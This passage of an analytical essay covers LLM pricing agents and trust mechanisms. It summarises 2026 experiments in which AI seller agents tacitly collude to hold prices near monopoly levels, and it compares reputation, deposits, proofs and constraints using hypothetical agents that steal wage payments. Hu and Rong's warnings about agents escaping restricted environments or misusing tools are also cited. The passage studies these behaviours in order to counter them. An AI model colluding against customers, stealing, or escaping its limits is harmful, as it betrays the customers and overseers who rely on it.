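Cooperation between suppliers can harm their customers. Suppose two cleaning firms let their agents set prices. If both charge a high price, each earns 3 points. If one undercuts the other, it earns 5 and its rival earns 0. If both charge a low price, each earns 1. The payoffs are the same as in the original cleaning example, but "cheating" now means offering customers a better deal.

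Each agent can threaten to drop its own price for good if the other undercuts it. When sellers keep prices high through such expectations, without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive when the threat works for two sellers:

δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + ρ(R − P))

Here ρ is the probability that a seller detects its rival's price cut. The formula is the deterrence condition rearranged, with ρ in place of d and no false marks. With the payoffs above, collusion requires a δ of at least 0.5 if sellers see every price cut, 0.67 if they see half of them and 0.91 if they see one in ten. Better records therefore help sellers collude in the same way that they help them trade honestly.

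Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents running a small open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and usually its rivals' prices too. The prompt also gave it a discount factor. The researchers ran each version of the experiment ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at an average price of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47 and close to the monopoly price of $1.92. Two agents told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price. When one patient agent could no longer see its rival's prices, the average fell to $1.58, 7% above the competitive price. Seeing each other's prices helped the sellers collude here.

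Adding sellers generally made collusion harder, but the effect was smaller than it appears from the published percentages. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured all three against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table shows the excess recalculated from their demand formula, assuming the market's other settings stayed the same.

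| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

By the same formula, the three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. The five sellers never settled on a common price. The figure for them is the lowest price in the final round, so it probably understates what customers paid.

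In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) also found that sellers usually colluded more when they could see each other's prices. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full history of both sellers' prices reached roughly the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price cut the excess over the competitive price by about half, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. When both changes were made and agents chose a range of prices only once every 50 rounds, 13% of the excess remained. Each figure comes from five runs, whose results varied widely.

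Hiding prices did not reliably restore competition, though. In another market, the cheaper seller won all the customers and no seller could charge more than 0.36. Customers paid 0.356 on average when two differently designed agents saw each other's prices, and they still paid 0.26, about twice the competitive level, when one agent couldn't see its rival's price. That agent had learned from its own sales that high prices remained profitable. These were single runs, but they illustrate why Bichler and colleagues warn against treating hidden prices as a general remedy.

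It is less clear that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues in which agents seemed to avoid price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. The paper also cautions that a link between agents' written reasoning and their prices doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the prices.

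In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers. The agents could not communicate, but each saw all four prices for the previous 20 rounds. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. When all four sellers ran the same model, the Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would make, the Gemini agents 72% and the DeepSeek agents 24%. The GPT agents captured none, but only because most of their markets drifted to prices so high that customers stopped buying.

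In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents responded to about half of new undercuts by lowering their own prices. After that, they did so only about one time in five, yet prices stayed high. Every Gemini agent had opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05. The agents then lowered their prices but mostly stopped changing them before reaching the competitive level. In mixed markets, the DeepSeek agents tended to charge a little less than the others and earned the most. Collusion in these markets may therefore depend more on the prices at which the models start and stop than on fear of punishment. If so, hiding price cuts from rivals might do little to end it.

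Mixing models didn't reliably help customers either. Sellers captured 31% of the extra profit across all of Lee's mixed markets and 40% in markets with one model, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

None of these experiments included a reputation registry. The sellers met the same rivals in every round and saw prices rather than logs. But a registry of detailed logs could give a cartel information it normally lacks. A cleaning firm might secretly offer one customer a discount, and a published log of that job would reveal the discount to every competitor. A registry can reduce this risk by publishing what an agent delivered but not what it charged. Competitors could still pose as customers and ask for quotes.

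### Who writes the assessment rule

A cartel becomes stronger if it also controls the assessment rule. Suppose the established cleaning firms run the registry and define low prices as "unfair dealing". A firm that undercuts them gets a bad mark even though its prices benefit customers. Under standing, other agents can refuse to deal with that firm and keep their good names, while under stern judging, any agent that deals with it loses its good name, so the boycott spreads to firms that had nothing to do with the dispute.

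Often a single company writes the rule. Hu and colleagues give the example of Uber, which may remove drivers whose ratings fall below a threshold it sets. A marketplace for agents would have the same power, and if it also sold its own cleaning agent, it could choose a rule that favoured its product.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes dividing this power. One body would write the norms, agents would do the work, and an independent body would check the results before anyone released them or took an irreversible step. The proposal is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token would run the system. The division would stop a marketplace from judging its own agent, but the established firms could still dominate the body that writes the norms.

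An agent with more future business to lose is hurt more by defying a bad norm. Suppose many customers want to keep mailing people who have asked them to stop, and the registry treats deleting those people's addresses as a breach. A cleaning agent that deletes them anyway is certain to get a bad mark. At a false-mark rate of 5%, the patient agent loses an expected 18.5 points (0.95 × 0.95 × 20.5) and the impatient agent (δ = 0.6) about 2.7. The prospect of future business, which gives an agent a reason to be honest, therefore also gives it a reason to obey a bad norm. Under each of the leading eight rules, the agent can regain its good standing by cooperating with a customer in good standing, which here means mailing people against their wishes.

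Strict rules hurt newcomers, who start without a record, even when the norms are good. Hu and Rong warn that reputation can widen existing inequalities because it takes time to build. Inflated ratings make an early complaint more damaging. According to Hu and colleagues, nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, so a new host with one bad review stands out. Keeping newcomers out also hurts customers if the established sellers are colluding, since a new seller has little to lose by undercutting them. In Keppo and colleagues' recalculated results, a market with five sellers had a third as much excess as a market with three.

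### What the alternatives need and when they act

Other ways of establishing trust can make up for some of these failures. Hu and Rong compare six methods, including reputation. The table draws on their comparison but uses "credential" for what they call a "brief".

| Ground for trust | What it needs | When it acts | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: the agent describes itself | Good faith | Before hiring | Finding suppliers and learning what they offer | Lies and honest mistakes |
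| Credential: somebody vouches for the agent | A reliable issuer that withdraws outdated credentials | Before hiring | Impersonation and false qualifications | Changes in conduct since the credential was issued |
| Proof: evidence that a computation or action took place as stated | A task that somebody can specify and check | Before the customer accepts the result | Wrong results and false accounts of the work | Harmful instructions that the agent follows correctly |
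| Stake: a deposit the agent can lose | A reliable way to establish fault | After a breach | Dishonesty that gains less than the expected loss | Attackers who will sacrifice the deposit |
| Reputation | Lasting names, honest reports and future business | After a breach, when later customers choose | Repeated bad work, including work that is hard to specify | First-time disasters and a single large betrayal |
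| Constraint: a technical limit on what the agent can do | A known danger and a barrier that holds | During the job | Forbidden actions, whatever the motive | Harm done through permitted actions |

The wage payments show how much the timing matters. Reputation costs the thief 16.6 points, so a deposit must cover the other 33.4 of the 50 points. At the same error rates, the deposit would have to be about 39 points (33.4/0.85). An honest agent would then lose to false marks about 2 of the 3 points it earns per job, and few honest agents would accept those terms.

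Proof can help if the customer checks it in time. The bank could require a signed instruction for each payment, with the employee's name and account, and reject any payment that doesn't match. But this proves only that the agent followed its instructions. If somebody has tricked the retailer into adding a false employee, the agent can still prove that it paid the person it was told to pay.

A constraint can make the theft smaller. If the bank releases only 5 points of wages at a time and waits for staff to confirm receipt before releasing more, the agent can steal at most 5 points before the retailer stops it. That is less than the 16.6 points it would lose, so reputation can again deter the theft. This example supports Hu and Rong's recommendation to combine reputation with limits on the damage that any single interaction can cause.

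Constraints have drawbacks too. Paying wages in ten instalments takes longer, and an agent with very narrow permissions may be unable to finish its work. Hu and Rong also list the risks that an agent will escape its restricted environment or misuse permitted tools. They warn that people who trust the restrictions may stop monitoring what the agent does within them.

A cartel could pass most of these checks. Its members could hold valid credentials, prove that they ran approved pricing software and post large deposits while overcharging every customer. Of the remedies in the table, only limiting what sellers know about one another's prices has experimental support against collusion, and it worked only partly in Bichler and colleagues' mixed market.

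### One layer among several, or none

Hu and Rong argue that agents need several kinds of trust at once, with stronger requirements as the possible harm grows. For reading public information, an agent's own description and any available credentials would be enough. For small, reversible payments, agents would need signed authorisation, a small deposit and a minimal reputation to get past the limits on new agents. For high-stakes actions, customers would demand proofs, larger deposits and narrow permissions. Where lives are at risk, people would also have to approve or supervise the action.

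In Hu and Rong's scheme, reputation can help a customer rank suppliers and decide how often to check them, but a good score never replaces a basic safeguard. Tomašev and colleagues give reputation more weight and would interfere less with agents that have earned a good one. Hu and Rong's approach is safer for the wage payments, because an agent waiting for a chance to steal a large sum would have an excellent score.

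De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) follow a similar principle in *ERC-8004*, the standard for agent registries on Ethereum. They say security should be proportional to the value at risk, in tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. But the standard leaves the choice to developers, and Hu and Rong note that the stronger checks bring no benefit unless customers require them.

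In their 2026 paper with Max Van Kleek, Hu and Rong take the more radical position that constraints should replace reputation. Besides the argument from identity, they warn of a "credibility trap", in which scores no longer reflect how agents behave but still reassure customers. A customer who sees 1,000 good reports may skip a check that would have caught a fraud. The score also gives attackers something to forge.

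This is a good reason not to let customers skip safeguards when a supplier has a high score, but a weaker reason to abolish scores. If a retailer checks every supplier's work in the same way, a misleading score can lead it to choose a worse cleaner, but the cleaner's work will still be checked.

The choice between a fixed rule and reputation depends largely on whether somebody can describe the harmful act in advance. A bank can block payments to unknown accounts, and a database can reject a command to delete everything. Nobody can write a complete rule for careful address cleaning, which involves thousands of small judgements about misspelt streets and possible duplicates. Reputation is a reasonable guide to such work because the errors are small, they recur and the retailer can correct them.

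Replacing reputation with constraints also leaves open who should write the rules. A marketplace that allows only approved suppliers can shut out a newcomer without giving it a bad mark, and the newcomer then has no record it can use to contest the decision.
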